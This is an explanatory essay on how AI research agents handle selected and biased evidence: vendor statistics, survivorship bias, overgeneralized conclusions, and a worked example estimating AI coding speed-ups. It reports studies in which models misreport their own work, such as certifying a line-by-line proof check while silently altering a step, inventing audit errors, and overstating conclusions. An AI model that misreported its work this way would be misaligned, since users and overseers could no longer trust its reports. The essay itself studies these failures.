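However, many of the disclosures were subtle. In one, the words "They came in on the B" meant that a customer had invested in the company, and a model might not have recognized this as a conflict of interest. A plain statement that a reviewer earns a commission might have more effect. Until someone tests that, an agent shouldn't assume that it has discounted a vendor's figure just because its notes mention who paid for it.

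### Why warnings also reduced trust in valid figures

Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions for getting models to check statistics. One, a general request to evaluate sources critically, had almost no effect on trust in impossible statistics. Another, a request to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, reduced that trust in all six models, though only slightly in Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3. But in every model except Opus 4.5, trust in valid statistics fell by a similar amount.

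The last instruction was a checklist of the exact types of flaw in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample size. No real agent would know in advance which flaws to look for, so this tested the best an instruction could do. The table shows the source preference index before and after adding the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
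| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism. This fits Sonnet 4.5, which lost much of its trust in valid statistics, but it is too harsh for GPT-5.4, which lost very little. Qwen3 and OLMo became more trusting of both valid and impossible statistics. The gap in trust between the two kinds grew in all six models, so the checklist improved discernment somewhat, but it also made three of the models less likely to use good evidence.

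The models probably responded to the presence of statistics without checking whether they were correct. A model that doesn't do the calculation can't easily tell a valid interval from an impossible one, so a warning about statistics affects both. The reviews of single claims also suggest this. When Pradhan and Goley asked the models to look for problems, all six criticized every valid claim as well as the flawed ones.

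#### What the internal probes found

Pradhan and Goley looked for the cause inside Qwen3 and OLMo, whose internal activity they could record. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a particular distinction in that activity. They tested each probe on a topic it wasn't trained on, so that it couldn't score well just by memorizing the wording. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

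When the models read the full chats, probes distinguished suitable methods from unsuitable ones with scores of 0.83 in Qwen3 and 0.92 in OLMo, but probes for valid and impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56. The statistics probes scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the analyst's claim alone, which suggests that the information became much harder to find once other sources were present.

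That second comparison overstates how well the probes did, because Pradhan and Goley counted a probe that was consistently wrong as a success. For example, a probe trained on the disease claims labeled the retention claims exactly backwards. This shows that the models' activity separated the two kinds of claim, but not that the models had a general idea of an impossible statistic. A probe trained and tested only on retention chats scored 0.995 in OLMo, so some trace of that flaw remained in the full chats, in a form that didn't carry over to other topics.

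Pradhan and Goley also scrambled the words of the analyst's message inside the model and restored them one layer at a time, to see which parts influenced the answer. Valid and impossible statistics produced nearly identical results in Qwen3. They ran these tests on the model before it had reasoned, so the results may not apply during a long chain of reasoning. The weakness was already present after the first stage of OLMo's later training.

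### A rate the model is told and counts it is shown

Vendors usually give a rate without the counts behind it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently models treat rates and counts.

They asked models to estimate how often a coin lands heads. In some trials, a model read a record of up to 64 tosses, or a summary of how many were heads. In others, the same model read only a source's statement of the probability. The researchers then added 16 new tosses and measured how much each estimate moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the original evidence was worth:

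$$w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here $m$ is the number of new tosses, $a$ is how strongly the final estimate follows the original evidence, and $S$ is how strongly it follows the new tosses. For an ideal observer who starts with 64 tosses, $a$ is about 0.78 and $S$ about 0.195, so $w=16\times0.78/0.195=64$.

Some small open models gave a stated rate far too much weight. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, it treated a stated rate as worth 288 tosses and a summary of 64 tosses as worth 57. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the stated rate at all. When the researchers instead asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, the weight Qwen3-8B gave a stated rate fell to 10 tosses.

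By contrast, the newer commercial models GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave a stated rate the same weight as 0.7 to 2.1 tosses, and a summary of 64 tosses the same weight as 39 to 66 tosses.

Suppose a vendor states that 80% of its customers succeed, and the agent then finds 16 randomly chosen customers, of whom 4 succeeded. A model that gives the vendor's rate the same weight as data from one customer would estimate a success rate of 28%, while a model that gives it the weight of 288 customers would estimate 77%.

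The smaller models also made little use of sample size. A summary of 64 tosses should carry eight times the weight of a summary of 8, but these models gave it only 0.7 to 3.5 times the weight. They might therefore treat "75% of 8 customers" almost like "75% of 64 customers".

Writing the counts down largely solved this problem. When three open models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts and added the new ones, and 64 tosses had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses whether they came as a record or a summary. The models' answers usually followed the written counts even when those counts were wrong. An agent should therefore write "20 of 29 sellers" in its notes instead of "69%", and let a program do the counting.

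These results don't show that newer models would resist an impossible statistic, because the stated rates came without a method or a confidence interval. The coin tosses also had no selection effect, so it would be a mistake for an agent to give 29 forum posts the full weight of 29 coin tosses, even if it counted the posts carefully.

### When to run the check separately

The agent should check a figure as a separate task if the figure could change the answer and the page gives enough numbers for a calculation. Including the check as one sentence in a larger task is much less effective. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models on 55 conference papers with 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors during an ordinary review and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check the paper's numbers, figures and references.

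Separate checks can report errors that don't exist. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the numbers in a subgroup analysis didn't add up, although its own working showed that they did. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) gave a model large batches of documents to search for planted errors. The model returned a neat table of invented errors, including a "telepathic squirrel".

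A program should therefore do the arithmetic. The model would copy the relevant numbers from the page, and the program would confirm that they appear there before calculating anything. The program could run a separate check for each kind of error, as *sciwrite-lint* (2026) does for scientific papers. That tool checks whether percentages add up to 100, whether totals match their parts and whether the sample size changes without explanation, although it uses a language model for these checks.

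The agent should check one claim at a time, before it compares that source with others. If a figure is inconsistent, the agent should leave it out of the estimate until it finds an explanation. Passing on a warning may not be enough, because Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often followed the analyst even after noticing the problem. Deleting only the impossible interval wouldn't be enough either, because the analyst was already very persuasive with a plausible method and no statistics.

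This procedure is a proposal. Pradhan and Goley showed that models can often find a flaw in a single claim, but they did not test whether feeding the result back would improve the final estimate. Zhu and colleagues ran the closest test, in which a second agent checked the important claims in a finished report. It kept the claims it could support, corrected those the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest. The agent helped, but its searches could return the same misleading documents again. An arithmetic check avoids this problem because it needs no search, but any false figure would pass if its numbers were consistent with each other. So would the 40% saving that a vendor had correctly calculated from the 200 customers who stayed.

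## Writing the conclusion and flagging what is missing

Even if an agent searches fairly, weighs its sources well and checks every figure, its conclusion can still mislead the would-be seller. If the agent writes "most sellers make a profit", she won't know that the claim rests on 29 people who chose to post.

No published study appears to measure how often research agents tell readers that the evidence is a selected sample. Lee has proposed an experiment in which models would estimate how likely each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials was to succeed, using the information available when the trial began. This would test whether models overestimate success, but not whether they warn readers about selected evidence, and Lee reports no results. The closest evidence on what agents write concerns a broader fault, claiming more than the sources support.

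### Conclusions that go further than their sources

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tests seven current systems for "smoothing", its term for drawing a conclusion more decisive than the cited documents warrant. The paper's software extracts a report's main conclusions and, for each one, collects passages from the cited documents that support it and passages that limit or contradict it. A language model then compares the conclusion with both sets of passages and scores it for smoothing from 1 (none) to 5. The table gives the range of results across four sets of research questions.

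| System | Materially smoothed (3 or more) | Severely smoothed (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open agent) | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open agent) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 23–35% |

These percentages may be too high. A human who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's verdicts of material smoothing. Two human scorers gave the same score only 58% of the time, though they rarely differed by more than one point.

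The systems often turned a result from one setting into a general rule, or combined several findings into a conclusion nobody had tested. Smoothing was worse when the agent was asked which of two approaches was more promising, because it dropped qualifications that complicated its choice. A question such as "Does this side business work?" probably has a similar effect, since it also invites a verdict.

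A small change of grammar can sometimes make a finding too general. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for summaries that turned a finding about particular people into a statement about a whole category, moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. An agent makes the first two changes when it shortens "20 of the 29 sellers who posted made a profit" to "sellers make a profit".

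DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model and human expert summaries of 100 medical articles, and found that the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

Most models overgeneralized more when they were told not to introduce inaccuracies. The instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralization rose from 26% to 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 11% to 4%, and none of the three Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts.

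All these models date from March 2025 or earlier. Singha Roy and colleagues' results show that newer systems still overstate their evidence, but the two studies can't show whether models have improved, because summarizing one abstract is much easier than combining dozens of documents and the studies scored different faults.

One possible cause is that models overrate the credibility of broad statements. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models gave broad scientific conclusions higher ratings than laypeople or experts did. The paper suggests that models may also fail to make the allowance for unpublished null results that scientists learn to make when they summarize many studies, but it did not test this.

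### Agents often haven't read what they cite

A source's caveats are usually in the body of the page, which agents often don't open. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. In more than two thirds of their reports, these agents opened none of the cited pages. An agent that reads only the search snippet of an income statement may never see that the table leaves out the 52% of participants who earned no commission.

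The researchers then gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially smoothed.

| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

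Instructions worked best when the model had the full documents. Using both made reports 1.3 to 1.4 times as long but usually left the main message unchanged. The new versions mostly dropped overconfident wording and added the conditions under which a finding held.

This method can't detect failures missing from the cited documents. An agent could summarize all 29 forum posts faithfully and get a perfect score without telling the would-be seller about the 971 people who didn't post.

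### Noticing that a list is incomplete

An agent can flag missing cases only if it notices they are missing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including survivorship bias. Each test gave a model two versions of a management decision that differed in a detail meant to trigger the bias. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias), survivorship bias averaged 0.41, among the highest of the 30, and GPT-4o scored 0.79.

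GPT-3.5 Turbo and a program that answered at random both scored about zero, so a low score doesn't prove that a model understood the problem. The models tested are also old, and the test recorded their decisions without checking whether they warned anyone.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the skill of noticing incompleteness. In its example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase doesn't appear in the official index of all papers, the answer is no, but if it doesn't appear in the top 20 search results, the answer is unknown. The main test kept the question and the listed facts the same and changed only what the text implied about whether the list was complete.

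When Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had to infer from the type of source whether a list was complete, they correctly answered "no" for 82–100% of the complete lists. But they also treated most incomplete lists as complete, correctly answering "unknown" at most 28% of the time. Gemma almost never gave that answer for incomplete lists.

The models did much better when the text stated outright whether the list was complete. When the rule was explained and they reasoned step by step, they answered both versions correctly in 95–100% of pairs. Telling them to answer "unknown" when in doubt worked less well. Qwen's unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but its needless "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%.

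Larger models may more reliably infer that a forum doesn't include every seller. Still, a reader agent could easily label its sources, for example "29 posts, incomplete, total number of sellers unknown", so that the model writing the report wouldn't have to infer this itself.

### Citing a source is not the same as questioning it

Models can be open about what influenced them without being critical of it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict news events. They added one misleading article to the material for each of 489 questions. The model adopted the article's evidence and cited it for 81.2% of questions, mentioned the article but resisted it for 14.7%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning the article for 2.5%.

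A reader of those forecasts could follow the citation to the misleading article, but would get no warning about it. If agents in general behave like this small model, the would-be seller's report will link to the success stories it relied on and give her no reason to doubt them.

The model's explanations were less revealing about evidence that had been removed. Sarfati and colleagues removed one genuine article at a time and found 460 cases where the forecast moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of them (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A missing source can therefore affect an answer without any sign of this in the explanation.

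Readers can't rely on a model's stated confidence for the warning either. Hu and colleagues misled models with truthful posts about news events. For 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, in at least half of all runs the model reported at least 80% confidence in its first reading of the posts and then accepted a claim that no single post established.

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that looks for this gap. It labels whether each post would establish the claim on its own, only makes it plausible, undermines it or is irrelevant. If the posts strongly promote a claim that none of them establishes, the monitor warns the agent, which can then answer "uncertain". With the monitor, four models' accuracy in deciding whether to accept claims rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points with fictional ones.

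These gains look less impressive compared with an agent that always answers "uncertain", which would have been right in 66% of cases. The test had 158 unsupported rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for every rumour. With the monitor, the four models reached 68–77% with fictional names and scored lower with real ones. Adding the "uncertain" option may also account for part of the gain. The monitor found direct support for only 39% of the true claims, partly because it can't combine evidence from several posts.

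The monitor's question is still worth asking before writing a conclusion. No single testimonial can establish that most sellers make a profit, so an agent that looks for one will find that its conclusion depends on an assumption about the sellers it hasn't read about.

### What the developers ask for

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to express as much confidence as the evidence warrants and to be skeptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. It also counts deliberately creating a false impression through true statements or selective framing as deception.

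OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told models not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. It also asked them to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, but warned against excessive hedging.

A report based on six chosen success stories would fall short of the spirit of both documents. But the rules about deception concern what a model does deliberately, and an agent that never noticed the missing sellers isn't hiding them. Its confidence may also honestly reflect the pages it read. To follow these norms, an agent has to examine how it came by its evidence as well as what the evidence contains.

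### A bad paragraph and its rewrite

Suppose the agent has the 29 forum posts. It has also learned that the company pays sellers to recruit and that the forum's moderators delete complaints. It might write this:

> Selling for this company works for most people. On the sellers' forum, 69% of members made a profit in their first year, and several now earn a full-time income. Successful sellers tend to be persistent and build a team early. Individual results may vary, and online accounts may not be representative.

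The 69% covers only people who posted about their first year, not all forum members, let alone all sellers. The advice about persistence comes only from people who succeeded. The caveat at the end is true, but the would-be seller can't work out from it which claim to doubt, in which direction or by how much. She could reasonably conclude that the real figure might just as well be 75%.

A better version would be:

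> You would probably not make a profit in your first year, although the evidence is thin. I found no count of how many people have joined this company or quit. The best evidence I found was 29 forum posts about the first year, 20 reporting a profit and 9 a loss. The true share of profitable sellers is almost certainly lower than in those posts, because the company pays sellers to recruit and the forum's moderators delete complaints. If profitable sellers were between 5 and 50 times as likely to post as the others, 4% to 31% of sellers made a profit. That range is my judgement; nobody has measured it. The successful sellers mention persistence and early recruiting, but I can't tell whether people who quit did the same things. An income statement that counts every participant and subtracts expenses would settle the question. I would ask the company for one before buying any stock.

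The rewrite answers the question first and then states that the denominator is missing. If the agent had found that 1,000 people joined, it should have written that 971 of them never posted.

The conclusion should also state the likely direction of the bias and give a reason for it. The direction depends on the source. Scientific papers usually overrepresent positive results, whereas a complaints board would overrepresent negative ones. For scientific papers, an agent can sometimes say roughly how strong the bias is. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) contrasts a psychology literature that presents about 92% of its hypotheses as successful with a project that replicated only about 36% of 100 studies. Chauhan also calculates that AI systems could amplify such a bias 2.18 times, but this is the product of three assumed factors (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), so an agent shouldn't quote it as a measurement.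 If the agent can't work out the direction, it should say so and give a wider range.

The agent states the assumption behind its range, so a reader who thinks the forum is less biased than the agent does can adjust the result. It puts each caveat next to the claim it limits. For example, the doubt about persistence applies to the advice to persist, not to the number of posts. If the agent had verified one seller's accounts, it could say that she earns a full-time income without a caveat about selection, because one case is enough to show that this is possible.

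Finally, the rewrite names a document she can ask for that would settle the matter, whereas "More research is needed" would not have given her a next step.

#### Stating what the agent searched

A reader also needs to know how hard the agent looked for failures. Xiao and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from a report alone whether its evidence was skewed by what the search displayed, what the agent chose to read or when it stopped. The agent could add a sentence such as "Four of my 12 searches looked for people who quit, and I could not open 9 of the 40 pages I selected."

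Software should fill in those numbers from the search log, because a model's account of its own work may be wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes runs in which a model reviewed a mathematical proof with a defective step. The model certified that it had checked the argument line by line, but it corrected the defective step when restating it and didn't mention the change. An agent could similarly write that it searched thoroughly for failures because good reports normally include that statement.

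### Do caveats make a report useless?

One objection is that the would-be seller asked for an answer, and an agent that qualifies every sentence leaves her no better informed. Readers learn to skip warnings that appear everywhere. Caveats can also protect the writer more than the reader, since nobody can blame a writer for being wrong if the report makes no definite claims.

This criticism is fair for stock disclaimers, which resemble the vague warning that made no detectable difference in López-Pérez and colleagues' urn experiment. A specific flag changes the answer. Removing the assumption about who posts would return the rewritten paragraph's figure from 4–31% to 69%, while removing the line about individual results would leave the bad paragraph's advice unchanged. An agent can apply this test to each caveat and delete any that would fit equally well in a report on another subject.

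A caveat can be specific and still have no effect on the conclusion. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that tested a hypothesis on artificial data and claimed to have refuted it. The agent asked whether its data might be harder than real data, called this "plausible", and then dismissed the idea with arguments that didn't address it. An earlier version of the experiment had reached 100% accuracy on the same task, which was strong evidence that the difficulty of the data had decided the result. After recognizing the problem, the agent should have withdrawn its claim or tested whether the data was too hard.

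Some evidence suggests that qualifications can make reports better. Singha Roy and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 revise their reports using the supporting and limiting passages that the scoring software had collected. Another model graded the reports against experts' lists of what a good answer should contain. Luna's score rose 4.4 points from 68.3, and Sonnet's rose 12.0 from 64.4. Revising without new material made the reports about 1.5 times as long but raised the scores by only 0.4 and 1.1 points, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, the reports revised with the passages were two to three times as long as the originals, and the grading didn't test whether anyone made a better decision after reading them.

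The rewritten paragraph is also about three times as long as the bad one. If the would-be seller wants a single sentence, the agent can write "Probably fewer than one in three sellers make a profit, judging by a forum that favors success stories." It should save longer explanations for claims that could change her decision, and it shouldn't add doubts where the evidence is good. For the university's trial of the sales course, it only needs to say that the course raised the share of sellers who made a profit by about 11 percentage points, or by 6 if none of the people the trial lost track of made a profit.

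## A full worked example on the speed-up from AI coding tools

The side business and the sales course are fictional, so their numbers are tidier than real ones. The speed-up from AI coding tools is a real topic, and the evidence on it is the same mix of success stories, vendor figures and measurements. Suppose that in December 2026 a software team's manager asks a research agent how much these tools will speed up her developers.

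The agent first needs a common unit, because "50% faster" can mean that a task takes half the time or that people do one and a half times as much work per hour. If a tool cuts the time for a task by a fraction $r$, work per hour rises by $r/(1-r)$. Halving the time therefore raises work per hour by 100%.

### A famous figure from 2022

The best-known number comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and paid up to $160 for a fast finish. They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed. The Copilot group took 71.17 minutes on average, and the others took 160.89.

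The agent can confirm that this is a 55.8% reduction in time, or 126% more work per hour. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89% less time. The averages also cover only the people who finished, 35 of the 45 with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without. If those who didn't finish were mostly slow workers who gave up, the measured time reduction is probably a little too low, since more of them were in the group without Copilot.

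The choice of task matters more. Participants did a small exercise with automatic tests they could see, whereas most professional work is in large existing projects. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which was about to release Copilot to the public.

*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) repeats the figure before analyzing Copilot usage, so the agent should count it only once. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect. In one of these, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), developers at Google were about 21% faster with AI.

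### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested AI on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

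The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the reduction was 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Screen recordings showed that developers spent less time writing code, but more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output.

This trial is often a poor guide to other developers, as Becker and colleagues warned. They found evidence that the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown. People who relied heavily on AI may also have been less likely to join. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he held back important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

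### The developers who refused to work without AI

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% among the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% among the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

Some people then posted that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) disputes this. The figure describes only ten people, and its interval includes zero. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown.

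The main problem was survivorship bias in reverse, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing from the data. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks. Some were also less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

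A participant told METR that he avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. Suppose he has one such task, along with ten 2-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time. If he submits only the ten short tasks, the trial measures a 10% saving. Across all eleven, AI cuts 40 hours of work to 20, a 50% saving.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low, but the trial can't show by how much. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, compared with about 6% in the original data. The reanalysis used assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high figure.

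The hidden benefit may also be smaller than it looks. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on that task, AI let him do something extra rather than saving him 18 hours, and that extra task may not have been worth 20 hours of work.

This problem also affects estimates based on records of AI use. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026, using a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and METR treats them as a rough upper limit. In a sample of eight contributions, about 47% of the estimated hours were for work that the staff member wouldn't otherwise have done.

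Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method on 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced work that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours unaided. Epoch AI also calls this an upper bound on the time saved.

### What developers and vendors report

People's estimates of their own gains are much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and those who replied may have been unusually enthusiastic. METR's own staff, who were familiar with the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

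METR also reports that developers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect by 40 percentage points, a fair rounding of the original paper's 39 points for estimates made afterwards and 43 for forecasts. But the agent shouldn't subtract 40 points from every self-report, because participants in the Copilot trial estimated a 35% increase in productivity, far below the measured 126% gain in work per hour.

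Larger surveys often measure something other than speed. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by Google's DORA research program. Over 80% of developers felt more productive, according to *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026). That figure is the share of developers who felt a gain, and it doesn't show whether the gain was 5% or 500%.

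Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses and reports that 62% have a favorable view of AI tools. That percentage covers only the 14,428 people who answered the question. Depending on what the others think, the share among all respondents could be anywhere from 29% to 82%. The respondents also don't represent all developers, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data points out.

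Changes over time can be just as hard to interpret. In Atlassian's annual survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved that year, so the drop may reflect different respondents, or developers who no longer remember how long the work used to take.

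Vendors' success stories add little to the estimate. Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report* (2026) includes case studies from Rakuten, CRED, TELUS and Zapier, but Anthropic sells coding tools and chose which customers to feature. According to the publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic also surveyed 132 of its own engineers, who reported a 50% productivity boost. These respondents weren't customers picked for their success, but they were judging their employer's product.

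### How much more work gets finished

Researchers can use company records to measure output without asking engineers how productive they feel. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the first full week of January 2026. Over the next four months, these engineers merged 24% more pull requests than expected from the output of colleagues who never used either tool (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the project.

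This study reduces survivorship bias by counting engineers who tried a tool in that week and then gave up. However, the engineers chose whether to adopt a tool. To check whether adopters already differed from the others, the researchers ran the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, and found no effect. A lasting difference between the groups is therefore less likely to explain the result, but the adopters might still have had busier projects from January. Everyone already had access to older AI tools, so 24% is only the additional gain from agents.

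The paper discloses that Microsoft sells AI tools and owns GitHub. It also quotes enthusiastic engineers, one of whom wrote, "I feel so much more productive, I am never going back." These engineers attended an internal event about the tools, so their quotes add no real support for the 24%.

AI coding tools can increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing adopters with similar users a year earlier. Three generations of AI tools together increased commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work that AI hasn't sped up as much, such as reviewing code.

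These results aren't fully independent of the others, since Demirer also worked on the Copilot trial and the GitHub study used Microsoft's internal data.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) gives similar evidence from August 2026. Based on 22 million automated workflows, it reports that most teams were starting more work but still weren't shipping faster. Confident Commit is a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells software for testing and releasing code and so benefits if customers believe that testing and release are the bottleneck.

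### The evidence side by side

The agent can now record its answers to the earlier questions about each source in one table.

| Evidence | Result with AI | Who is counted | Who or what is missing | Comparison | Publisher's interest | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 55.8% less time | 70 freelancers who finished | 25 who didn't; large projects | Random group without Copilot | Microsoft and GitHub sell Copilot | Too high for ordinary work at the time |
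| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 19% more time | 16 experts on familiar projects | Heavy AI users; some held-back tasks | Random tasks without AI | Sells no coding tool | Too pessimistic for most developers |
| METR follow-up, from August 2025 | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) | 57 developers | People and tasks with the most to gain | Random tasks without AI | Sells no coding tool | Too low |
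| METR survey, early 2026 | 3 times the speed, 1.4–2 times the value | 349 technical workers | About 98% of those emailed | Respondents' own guesses | Sells no coding tool | Too high |
| DORA survey, 2025 | Over 80% feel more productive | Nearly 5,000 professionals | People who didn't respond | Respondents' own impressions | Google sells AI tools | Probably too high; gives no size |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | 62% favorable | 14,428 who answered | Other respondents; people who rarely visit the site | None | Sells services to developers and AI firms | Unclear; doesn't measure speed |
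| Anthropic case studies, 2026 | No typical figure | Four chosen customers | All other customers | Customers' own accounts | Sells coding tools | Too high |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, early 2026 | 24% more merged pull requests | Active engineers who adopted early | Later adopters; less active engineers | Forecast based on non-users | Microsoft sells AI tools | Unclear: adopters chose themselves, but already had older AI |
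| Demirer and colleagues, 2022–2026 | 180% more commits, 30% more releases | Over 100,000 GitHub developers | Most internal company software | Similar users a year earlier | Used Microsoft data | Probably too high if people adopt tools when starting projects |

Averaging these results would be meaningless because they measure different things, and several describe tools that few developers would choose today. The agent should base its answer mainly on the two studies of output from 2026, and use the METR follow-up and survey to judge how far the true speed-up might be above or below their estimates.

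### The answer

A careful agent could write:

> Your developers will probably finish about 20–100% more work per hour with current AI agents than with no AI, and my best guess is 40%. This range is my judgement, because I found no trial of the tools on sale in late 2026. Microsoft engineers who adopted agents in January merged 24% more code changes, on top of any benefit from older AI tools. A study of GitHub developers found 30% more releases. The tools have improved since, so I think the gain is now larger. The top of my range matches the gain technical workers reported for themselves this spring, which was probably too optimistic at the time. Some coding tasks will go several times faster, but your team will still need time to review, test and release the code. The gain will probably be smaller if your developers are experts maintaining a large, old system, and larger if they are starting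 new projects. You may also see a 2022 result that AI makes developers 55% faster and an early 2025 result that it makes them 19% slower, but neither describes current tools.

This answer keeps the benefits and the doubts in proportion. If the agent had relied only on randomized trials, it might have told the manager to expect almost no gain, because the most recent trial couldn't include the developers who gained most. Or it might have taken the success stories at face value and told her to expect three times the output and cut her team accordingly.

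### Where the procedure needed judgement

The choice of outcome had the largest effect. For the same GitHub developers, the agent could have reported a gain of 180% or 30%. It chose finished work because a manager presumably cares about what reaches customers. A scientist who wants to know how quickly she can write a short program for her own use should get a much higher figure.

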